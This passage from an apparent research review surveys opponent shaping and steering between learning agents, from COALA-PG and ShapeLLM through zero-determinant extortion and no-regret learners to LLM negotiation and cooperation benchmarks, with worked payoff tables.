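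The results were similar in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to use the beam less and do more of the cleaning. Even so, the naive partners earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. When COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group, they shared the cleaning more equally with each other and earned more than agents trained by other methods. Each of these experiments used five random seeds.

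### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the method to language models. Both agents in the experiments are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. A prompt describes the payoffs, and the model answers with one token, such as C or D.

A naive learner's prompt includes both players' last moves. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial, which gives the shaper context without a long transcript. A trial has five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates with PPO after each episode, and the shaper updates after the trial.

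Garcia Segura and colleagues then had each pair play 100 games without further learning. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, and mutual defection earns each 1. These are the average rewards per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner | Sum without and with a shaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 2.00, 4.06 |
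| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 4.00, 3.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 2.60, 7.92 |

The shaper doubled the collective return in the Prisoner's Dilemma but took nearly all of it. In Chicken, two naive learners always settled on one swerving and the other driving straight, and the shaper only made sure that it was the one driving straight. In Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs ended up hunting hares. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner in this game and led its partner to hunt the stag instead.

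In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner cooperated with a shaper that almost always defected, although the learner could have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting. The shaper had reduced its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and then reduced it slowly. By the end, the learner may have tried defection too rarely to discover that defecting earned more.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 6. The shaper earned 5.88 and the naive learner 2.86, close to full cooperation. Without the bonus, the two together earned about 5.9 points a round, compared with 2 for naive pairs. The naive learner still had a reason to defect, so the shaper had to make cooperation worthwhile for it. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because in the resulting equilibrium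 the shaper cooperated and the naive learner defected.

They checked the results in several ways:

- The shaper succeeded against partners that initially chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Its average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma was between 3.95 and 3.99.
- When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and its partner 0.53. Listing the actions in reverse order gave 3.99 and 0.02, but only after the researchers added an incentive to explore.
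- Giving a naive learner counts of the current episode's outcomes did not turn it into a shaper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair still defected. In Chicken, the better-informed agent earned 2.60 with one choice of action labels and 1.00 with another, so its success depended on how the models happened to start.

These checks show that the training procedure is fairly robust, though the researchers adjusted its settings for different games and partners. They don't show that a trained shaper can handle an unfamiliar partner, because Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each kind of partner and tested it with the partner it had trained with. They also don't mention resetting the naive learner between trials, a step Khan and colleagues included. A shaper may therefore have learned to steer one continuing learner instead of acquiring a reusable skill.

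### Shaping agents that adapt within an episode

A partner whose network has memory can learn *in context*, which means it changes its behaviour in response to what it has observed while its weights stay fixed. Another agent can therefore shape what it learns during an episode, even though freezing its weights stops its long-term learning.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this to produce cooperation without separate naive learners and shapers. They trained recurrent networks on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed partners, whose probabilities of cooperating, given the last round's moves, were drawn at random. The agents weren't told which partner they faced.

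An agent benefits from adapting when its partners vary. In this version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. By Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, against a partner that responds only to the player's last move, cooperating earns more in the long run if the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds 1/2. If such a partner's two probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1, its reciprocity would exceed 1/2 one time in eight. An agent therefore has to observe its partner for a few rounds before it can tell whether to cooperate.

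Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed partners. It learned to identify each partner's strategy and move towards a best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent adapted by cooperating even when it got the smaller share.
3. They trained two of the extorting agents against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during an episode, and weight updates then made this behaviour more lasting.

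The full experiment combines these pressures. The fixed partners keep each agent adaptive, which makes it vulnerable to extortion by the other learning agent, and mutual extortion moves both towards cooperation. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other across ten random seeds with either of two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and the other was Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the game and uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds.

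Training led to mutual defection when the fixed partners were removed, and also when agents were told the fixed partners' exact strategies and whether they were facing another learning agent. An agent with this information does not have to infer how to respond from its partner's behaviour, so the partner has less opportunity to shape it. The second change is especially informative because it removed the need to identify partners while keeping them varied.

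The steps were less reliable with A2C. In the third step, pairs of extorting agents became more cooperative at first, but some later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unknown whether the process works in larger groups or in games such as Cleanup.

### Training costs and unfamiliar partners

Each trial includes many updates by the partner but gives the shaper only one total reward to improve. In matrix games, Lu and colleagues ran MFOS in batches of 4,096 parallel trials with 100 partner updates each, or about 410,000 partner updates per batch. This was feasible because each partner's policy had only a few parameters. Weis and colleagues avoided repeated weight updates within a trial, but each PPI agent still learned from 200,000 games between fixed partners and 600,000 further games. Each game had 100 rounds with two possible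 moves, for a total of 80 million rounds.

Starting each trial with a new partner also requires a partner that the designer can reset or simulate. A person or another company's system would keep what it had learned from the first trial. A designer could train a shaper on simulated learners instead, but the shaper's plan may fail if the real partner learns differently. In the five-episode example, suppose agent 2 moves y only a tenth of the way to x after each episode, instead of half. If agent 1 keeps to its planned values of x, its total falls from 4.91 to −1.91, so it would have done better to leave x at 0. A shaper with context could detect the slow response and adjust if it had trained with slow learners.

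Most tests change the partner's starting policy but keep its learning algorithm the same. Khan and colleagues went further and paired different kinds of shapers, all trained only against naive learners, in the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two Shaper agents earned 16.5 each, less than Shaper and a naive learner earned with each other (22.4 and 21.5). Shaper and MFOS earned 7.3 and 5.1, only slightly more in total than two naive learners. Two Good Shepherd agents earned nothing. Shaper and Good Shepherd did better, earning 28.6 and 20.2. Success with naive learners was therefore a poor predictor of how two shapers would do together.

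Even agents with shared goals struggle to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. *CooT* calls this a major challenge and trains agents to adapt in context. Further training with each new partner is impractical if the agents meet only a few times. The experiments with COALA-PG and in-context adaptation suggest that a mixed training group can help, but in both cases the shapers cooperated with partners trained by the same method.

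## Conditions under which a weaker agent can steer a stronger one

The trained shapers in the previous section mostly had more memory or training than the learners they steered, but a weaker agent can sometimes steer a stronger one. The weaker agent may have less memory, computation, or information about the other agent, or less power over the other agent's payoffs. Having less memory or computation does not prevent steering, and lacking information prevents only some forms of it. But an agent with no power over a selfish learner's payoffs can't give it a reason to change. Below, A is the agent that steers and B is the agent that learns.

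### Tit-for-tat against any learner

Suppose A plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It cooperates in the first round and then copies B's last move, so it remembers one move and calculates nothing. B may be a large network with a long memory, but the only thing about the past that affects its future points is whether A is about to cooperate or defect. B therefore has a best plan that depends on A's next move alone, which leaves three plans to compare:

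| B's plan | B's points | B's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − γ) |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − γ²) |

Steady cooperation is at least as good for B as constant defection if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which requires a discount factor γ of at least 1/2. It is at least as good as alternation if 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which requires γ to be at least 2/3. Steady cooperation is therefore B's best response only if γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5, defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8, so B does best by alternating. Below γ = 1/4, B does best by always defecting.

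If γ is above 2/3, a more capable B may discover cooperation sooner, but it can't find a better strategy. When both agents cooperate, each earns 3 points a round. A never gets ahead of B, because B takes a 5-point lead when it defects on A, and A only draws level when it defects in return. If the game has a known last round, B gains by defecting in that round, which leaves A with 3 fewer points.

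### Why a longer memory does not help

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that B gains no advantage from a longer memory of play if A's strategy is fixed and depends only on the last round. In a repeated game, the available moves and payoffs are the same in every round. Press and Dyson contrast this with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

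Let H₀ be the last round, which both agents remember, and H₁ the earlier rounds, which only B remembers. A's next move a depends on H₀ alone. Averaged over the earlier rounds, the probability of moves a and b is therefore

P(a, b | H₀) = P(a | H₀) · P(b | H₀)

P(b | H₀) = Σ_H₁ P(b | H₀, H₁) · P(H₁ | H₀)

The second line describes a strategy that uses only the last round. If B played it instead, both agents would earn exactly the same on average.

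For example, suppose that after a round of mutual cooperation, B always cooperates if A has cooperated for the last ten rounds, and cooperates half the time if not. If A meets this condition in 80% of the rounds that follow mutual cooperation, B cooperates in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of them. A simpler B that cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation would do equally well.

Memory can still be useful despite the proof. The 80% depends on how A plays, so B's equivalent short-memory strategy is different for each A. A longer memory can help B work out which strategy A is using, and it can matter when A is learning too. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) studies two gradient learners in games of pure conflict such as matching pennies. One could respond to the last round and the other had no memory. The agent with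 memory learned to exploit the other, which pushed both towards the Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, both earn zero on average at that equilibrium, so the advantage did not last. The paper also cites earlier work in which learners with different memory lengths earned different payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A shorter memory therefore doesn't hinder an agent that keeps to a fixed strategy, but it may be a disadvantage to one that is still learning.

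### How extortion works

Tit-for-tat leads to an equal split, but a one-round memory is enough to enforce an unequal one. Let A cooperate with probability p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only A did, p₃ after only B did and p₄ after neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with these outcomes in the long run. A cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. This share must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, since each outcome sets A's probability of cooperating in the next round. Subtracting one from the other gives

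(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

This is true whatever B does. A can now choose its probabilities so that the four coefficients equal

φ · [ (A's payoff − 1) − χ · (B's payoff − 1) ]

for each outcome, where φ is a small positive number. The long-run average of this expression is then zero, so the average payoffs s_A and s_B satisfy

s_A − 1 = χ · (s_B − 1)

The number χ is the *extortion factor*. At χ = 3, A gains three times as much as B over the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. Press and Dyson derived such relations from a determinant that equals zero and called the strategies *zero-determinant strategies*. Their example uses χ = 3 and φ = 1/26:

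| Who cooperated last round | A's payoff − 1 | B's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | A's probability of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only A | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only B | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. A then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points and B averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. If B always defects, A soon stops cooperating and both earn 1. No strategy earns B more than 1.91, and every point B adds to its own average adds 3 to A's.

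If learner B starts out always defecting, it can still learn to cooperate. When B cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1 point in that round. A cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26 and, once it has cooperated, continues cooperating with probability 1/2 each round while B defects. B can therefore expect 7/13 rounds in which it earns 5 points instead of 1, so it gains 2.15 points from those rounds and 1.15 overall.

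A greedier strategy gives B less reason to start cooperating. The net gain is 15/(1 + 4χ), which falls to 0.37 at χ = 10. As χ grows, A's best average approaches 4.33, but B's approaches 1, the score it could get by defecting. In simulations with χ = 5, Press and Dyson had B take small steps that raised its own score. B reached full cooperation every time, leaving A with 3.94 and B with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

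Other zero-determinant strategies fix B's average score whatever B does. For example, if A cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B averages 2 points a round. A single strategy of this kind gives B no reason to learn anything, but A can switch between several, giving B a high score whenever B's recent moves have some property A wants, such as a particular pattern over the last 1,000 rounds. A can therefore steer B towards behaviour that has nothing to do with cooperation. A can't fix its own score this way, because that still depends on B.

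### Refusing an extorter

If B realises that A could change its strategy, it can instead defect until A offers a better split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. In the example with χ = 3, B loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, and A loses 2.73. A might then reduce χ, perhaps to 1, which gives both agents equal scores. But if A will never change, B loses points by refusing and gains nothing.

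Whether extortion works therefore depends partly on whether B believes A is committed. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may be less inclined to punish a program if they don't expect it to respond to punishment, though the result doesn't show that this was their reason.

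Two agents with fixed extortion strategies also do badly against each other, earning 1 point each. The extorting agents in the previous section avoided this only because they kept learning.

A strategy that steers one learner well may be a poor choice in a population, where successful strategies spread and meet copies of themselves. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, found that zero-determinant strategies are not stable under evolution. An extorter that could recognise its own kind and treat it better would have an advantage, but they expect the advantage to be short-lived because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. *The Art of War* (2015) also stresses how a strategy performs against itself.

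### Games in which the situation changes

In a game like Harvest, the payoffs depend on a state that changes over time. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-determinant strategies to such games and adds a way to learn them. It proves that, under a condition involving only pairs of consecutive steps, A can enforce a linear relation between the two agents' discounted returns against any B, including one with a longer memory. In the simplest case, A offsets in each round whatever B added to the difference in payoffs in the previous round. In games with a changing state, A may have to carry the correction over several rounds.

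McAvoy and colleagues' "enforcer" trains two neural networks, one for its strategy and one that tracks the corrections still to be made. At each step, it adjusts both to come closer to meeting a set condition, which was mostly equal payoffs. After training against 100 random fixed partners in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the enforcer had learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat. It also succeeded in a two-state version of the Coin Game.

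Another test had three levels of cooperation. Mutual mild cooperation gave each agent 2 points, mutual full cooperation gave 1.5 and mutual defection gave 0. When payoffs are equal, B can raise its own only by raising both, so the enforcer gave B a reason to choose mild cooperation. This worked even when the researchers targeted a payoff relation that no strategy can enforce exactly.

The enforcer's goal also matters while B is still learning. McAvoy and colleagues compared fixed strategies for A against a selfish learner, B, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, B soon cooperated and both payoffs rose together. Against win-stay, lose-shift, B also learned to cooperate, but slowly, and A's payoff could fall along the way. Against most fixed strategies, B's best response is to always defect. Commitment is therefore useful only if A's strategy rewards B for the right behaviour.

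These games had only a few states and two agents in symmetric positions. The theory places no limit on B's memory or computation, but it hasn't shown that a small agent could learn such a strategy in an environment like Cleanup.

### Committing against a no-regret learner

An agent with little computation can also steer one of the standard learning algorithms from game theory. A learner's *regret* after n rounds is

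Regret = (1/n) · [ max_b Σ_t u_t(b) − Σ_t u_t(b_t) ]

where b_t is the action it took in round t and u_t(b) is what action b would have earned against A's actual move. A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret approaches zero or less however A plays. Exponential weights, for example, makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives its expected regret as at most 2h√(ln k / n), with k actions and payoffs between 0 and h. With two actions, payoffs up to 4 and 10,000 rounds, this is less than 0.07 points a round.

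Consider this game, with A's payoffs first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A always earns 1 point more by playing up, so two naive learners settle on up and left, for payoffs of 2 and 1. If A always plays down instead, B learns to play right and the payoffs are 3 and 1. A does better still by playing down just over half the time, at random. B still prefers right, and the payoffs are close to 3.5 and 0.5. A's Stackelberg value, its best payoff from committing first, is therefore 3.5. (If B is indifferent, the definition assumes it picks the response A prefers.)

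*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour et al., 2022) states that, under mild conditions on the game, A can secure almost the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner by playing the same mixture in every round. If A's mixture never changes, one response is best in the long run, and a learner that keeps choosing anything else will have regret. A only needs to randomize with fixed weights, however much computation B has. Finding the right weights is also manageable, since a program with both players' payoff tables can compute the Stackelberg value in polynomial time.

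The guarantee weakens with more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which A faces two learners and gets less than its Stackelberg value. A can still secure a different value, which is calculated by allowing the learners' responses to A to be correlated.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows a limit of this approach. A no-regret learner judges each action against the moves A actually made, so it ignores the effect of its own cooperation on A's later moves. In every round, defecting earns B at least 1 point more than cooperating, whatever A does. If B cooperated in 10% of rounds, its average regret would be at least 0.1 per round, so it has to stop cooperating almost entirely. Tit-for-tat can't change this, and A's Stackelberg value in the one-round game is only 1. Tit-for-tat and extortion work on learners that compare the long-run results of whole strategies,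 as reinforcement learners with a high enough discount factor can.

### Learners that A can exploit further

Some no-regret learners let A earn more than its Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed this for *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action whose past average is clearly below the best. Exponential weights is one of them. Hartline gives an example with these payoffs (one small payoff is set to 0.1 here):

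| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A's Stackelberg value is 0. It earns 2 only when it plays down and B plays right, but B prefers middle if A plays down more than half the time. A can get around this by playing up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. Suppose for simplicity that B always picks the action with the best total so far:

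| Rounds | A plays | B plays | Totals for left, middle, right at the end | A earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

A averages 0.9 points a round. B earns a total of 0, but it has no regret because playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more. Its mistake was to play *right* for 450 rounds in which *middle* would have earned 1 point each time, because it was still counting the 500 early rounds that had made *middle* look bad.

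A *no-swap-regret* learner avoids this mistake. For each action it has used, it checks whether another would have done better in the rounds where it used that action. Against such a learner, A can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. This follows from grouping the rounds by B's action. Within each group, A's moves form some mixture, and B's action must be close to a best response to that mixture. By definition, A can't average more than its Stackelberg value in such a group, apart from a small amount that shrinks with B's regret. The same is therefore true of the average over all groups.

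Even a small regret can matter in practice. In one of Hartline's examples, A earns 1 only if it plays up and B plays left, and otherwise earns 0. When A plays up, B earns 0.01 more from right than from left. When A plays down, B earns 0 either way. A's Stackelberg value is 0, but if B tolerates an average regret of 0.005 a round, it might keep playing left while A plays up half the time, which earns A an average of 0.5 a round.

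Deng and colleagues proved that an agent steering a no-regret learner can't earn more than its Stackelberg value if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The trained shapers that won at matching pennies did so because their opponents made only a few updates and were not no-regret learners over that span.

Computation matters more when A tries to exceed its Stackelberg value, because A must plan a sequence of moves while B's totals change. Deng and colleagues described this as a control problem and left open how to solve it efficiently. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), that description didn't provide an efficient general method. An agent with little computation can keep playing a good mixture but may be unable to find the best way to exploit a learner.

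### What the steering agent has to know

To choose the right mixture, A needs to know how B will respond. In the game with moves up and down, A plays down 51% of the time because it expects B to switch to right when A plays down 50% of the time. Suppose B actually earns only 2/3 of a point from down and right, instead of 1. B then won't switch until A plays down 60% of the time, so it will keep playing left, and A will average 1.49 instead of the 2 it would earn by playing up every time.

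An agent A that wants to steer a learner B could try to learn B's payoffs by watching it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that this isn't always possible, because a no-regret learner has enough freedom to hide its payoffs. The paper constructs two games in which A has the same payoffs and B has different ones. Whatever method A uses, some no-regret learner keeps A below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

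With more information about how B learns, A can succeed. Zhang and colleagues show that a good estimate of B's payoffs is enough, as long as A needs only a vanishing share of the rounds to obtain it. A then commits to a mixture with a margin for error, such as playing down 55% of the time instead of 51%. They give methods for two cases:

- B has two actions, and each update increases its payoff against A's current mixture.
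- B uses a known type of gradient method, and A knows its step sizes.

Other ways of steering require different information. Tit-for-tat needs only B's last move and a way to tell cooperation from defection, though telling them apart is itself a problem in a game like Cleanup. A doesn't need to know B's learning rule or exact payoffs, but it can't be sure tit-for-tat will work without knowing whether B gains enough from A's cooperation. An extorter needs both agents' payoffs to calculate its four probabilities. The enforcer of McAvoy and colleagues needs to observe B's rewards while it learns, but not B's learning rule. An agent with less information can therefore still steer if the other's payoffs have a simple structure that it knows.

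### Power over the other agent's payoffs

If A can't change B's payoffs enough, no amount of memory, computation or information will help it steer a selfish learner. In Wolfe and Plotkin's version of the game, where cooperating costs B an amount c and A's cooperation is worth b to B, tit-for-tat repays B one round later. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for B if γb is at least c. With a cost of 1:

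| Value to B of A's cooperation | Lowest γ at which B cooperates |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | None |

These thresholds follow from the payoffs and don't depend on B's abilities or on how much A gains from B's cooperation. A may depend on B for almost everything and still steer it, provided B wants something A can withhold. But a heavily dependent A loses more when B refuses an unfair split, so it would probably have to settle for less.

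The stronger agent's payoff without cooperation also matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Press and Dyson found that an extorter gives a learner that always defects a reason to start cooperating only if mutual defection pays less than the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. If those payoffs are 5 and 0, the threshold is 2.5. A naive learner would therefore not start cooperating if mutual defection paid 2.6, even if mutual cooperation paid 3.

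### When the conditions hold

A weaker agent's chances of steering a stronger one thus depend on five conditions, some of which have better support than others:

| Condition | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| A has enough power over B's payoffs | Calculation for tit-for-tat; its application to unequal agents is an inference |
| A holds its strategy, or changes it more slowly than B learns | Proofs for fixed strategies; a finding on relative learning rates |
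| B has not committed first | Follows from the extortion formula; proved in a model of competing firms |
| B explores | Simulations with a policy gradient learner |
| B is patient | Calculation for tit-for-tat and extortion |

A weaker agent, A, may be able to steer a stronger one, B, by committing to a strategy or updating it more slowly. If A keeps a zero-determinant strategy fixed, B can't escape the relation it sets between their scores, however quickly B changes its own strategy. If A does adjust its strategy, Press and Dyson advise doing so slowly, because it takes many rounds to see how B is responding. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) cites a similar finding from a setting in which people adapt to the program that classifies them, where either side can become the leader depending on their relative learning rates.

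To gain from being slow, A probably has to judge each strategy by what it earns after B has adapted. In the game with moves up and down, a slow naive learner would drift towards up, because up earns 1 point more against whatever B is currently doing. An agent with few resources might judge strategies this way by trying each one for a long time before comparing it with another, though this is an inference from the theory.

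**A partner that has not committed first.** An agent can commit by giving false information to its own learning algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse two firms whose no-regret agents choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the price is 1 minus total production. A firm that reports a lower cost to its agent makes it produce more, and the other firm's agent then responds by producing less:

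| Costs the firms report | Production | Profits | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6, 1/6 | 0.028, 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 0.031, 0.016 | 0.047 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 0.020, 0.020 | 0.040 |

A firm that misreports alone gets its Stackelberg value even if its algorithm is no better than its rival's. If both misreport, both get less than if both had told the truth. A stronger agent that can commit first could therefore become the leader, and a weaker one that also tries to lead may make both worse off. In the table, the misreporting firm gains less than its rival loses, so successful steering can lower the collective return.

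**A partner that explores.** After mutual defection, tit-for-tat and the extortion strategy above keep defecting until B cooperates. If B always defects, it will never learn that cooperation pays. McAvoy and colleagues observed a related problem when they paired their enforcer with a policy gradient learner in a game where only occasional rounds gave any reward. Average payoffs rose over 100 runs, but in some runs the learner made little progress even though the enforcer's strategy already rewarded cooperation. A could reduce the problem by sometimes cooperating first.

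B's exploration helps A lead B to something that benefits B, but it can also help B escape exploitation. In the ShapeLLM experiments, the learner kept cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected, possibly because the learner had stopped trying defection.

Extortion requires a more patient partner than tit-for-tat does. Suppose both agents are defecting and B considers cooperating once before defecting again. B loses 1 point now by cooperating. If A plays tit-for-tat, B gains 4 extra points in the next round, so cooperating once is worthwhile if B's discount factor γ is above 1/4. If A uses the extortion strategy with χ = 3, the extra points are less certain and may come later, so γ has to be above about 0.63. If A doesn't know how patient B is, it therefore has a better chance with tit-for-tat, though even then B will cooperate in every round only if γ is at least 2/3.

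## What experiments with unequal agents show

The conditions for steering a stronger agent come mostly from proofs and small calculations. Experiments with unequal agents test these conditions only in part, because many use agents that respond to each other but don't learn. Depending on the experiment, the weaker agent may be a less capable model, have less physical force, earn smaller rewards, have less to offer its partner or belong to a minority.

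### Negotiations between language models

When two language models negotiate, their weights stay the same, so one can influence the other's behaviour but not its long-term learning. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to test whether a more capable model creates value for both sides or takes it from the weaker one. They measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, and varied how many tokens a model could use for reasoning. In the three types of game, up to ten agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided which shared projects to fund.

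The joint surplus rose with model capability, and so did the amount that stronger models took from weaker ones. For example, two weak agents might find a deal worth 60 points and split it equally. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, finds a deal worth 90 and keeps 65, the total rises by half, but the remaining weak agent gets 25 instead of 30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that benefits someone and harms no one. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably lead to better deals.

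A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compares each outcome with a fair one. For dividing items and negotiating accords, the fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the example, if the agents can split the 90 points in any way and get nothing without a deal, the fair split is 45 each. Its product is 2,025, compared with 1,625 for the actual split of 65 and 25, in which the stronger agent took 20 points more than its fair share.

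It is less clear which game protects the weaker side. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining handled gaps in capability more stably than the other two games. But in the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in dividing items and in negotiating diplomatic accords. The latter appears to be the same kind of game as treaty bargaining. Exploitation was less marked in the budgeting game, but agents there had trouble coordinating when money was scarce, and failing to agree does little to protect the weaker side. Adding agents may not help either. In preliminary tests with more than two agents, more capable models kept their advantage, which sometimes grew as coalitions formed.

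Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also found that capability determines how much value agents create. In 9,840 negotiations between language models, a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases. But they attribute the division of the surplus to the models' developers and to the two sides' patience. The most capable tier of models took longest to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the least capable. For an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.4, a deal in the third round is worth 0.4² = 16% of the same deal in the first. Overall, the agents gave up 33.8% of the highest possible discounted surplus.

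In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models their partner's preferences. The models represented these accurately in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get a better deal. An agent that wants to steer another must therefore also know how to use such information.

Weaker models can make up some of the difference with a harness, a program around the model that supports its work. In *PieArena* (2026), a harness helped weaker negotiating models a lot and frontier models only modestly. An older comparison of six models, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, found that even the most powerful ones sometimes lost to weaker opponents.

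### Reasoning ability and cooperation

Earlier studies had found that language models trained to reason cooperate less than other models in social dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models without reasoning now defect too. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, five of the six defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

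The researchers then changed the games in ways that can, in theory, sustain full cooperation between selfish agents:

- With *repetition*, the same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- With *reputation*, agents get new partners each round and see how those partners have behaved.
- With *mediation*, an agent can let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
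- With *contracts*, agents agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan and the group voted on the proposals. The table shows average payoffs over all four games and all combinations of models, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Change to the game | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
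| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's payoffs. A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Contracts make this possible by moving points between agents.

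Contracts and mediation raised the collective return most but also left the weakest model furthest behind. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 0.6 with either mechanism, compared with about 0.15 with repetition. A mechanism protects only agents that use it properly, and GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

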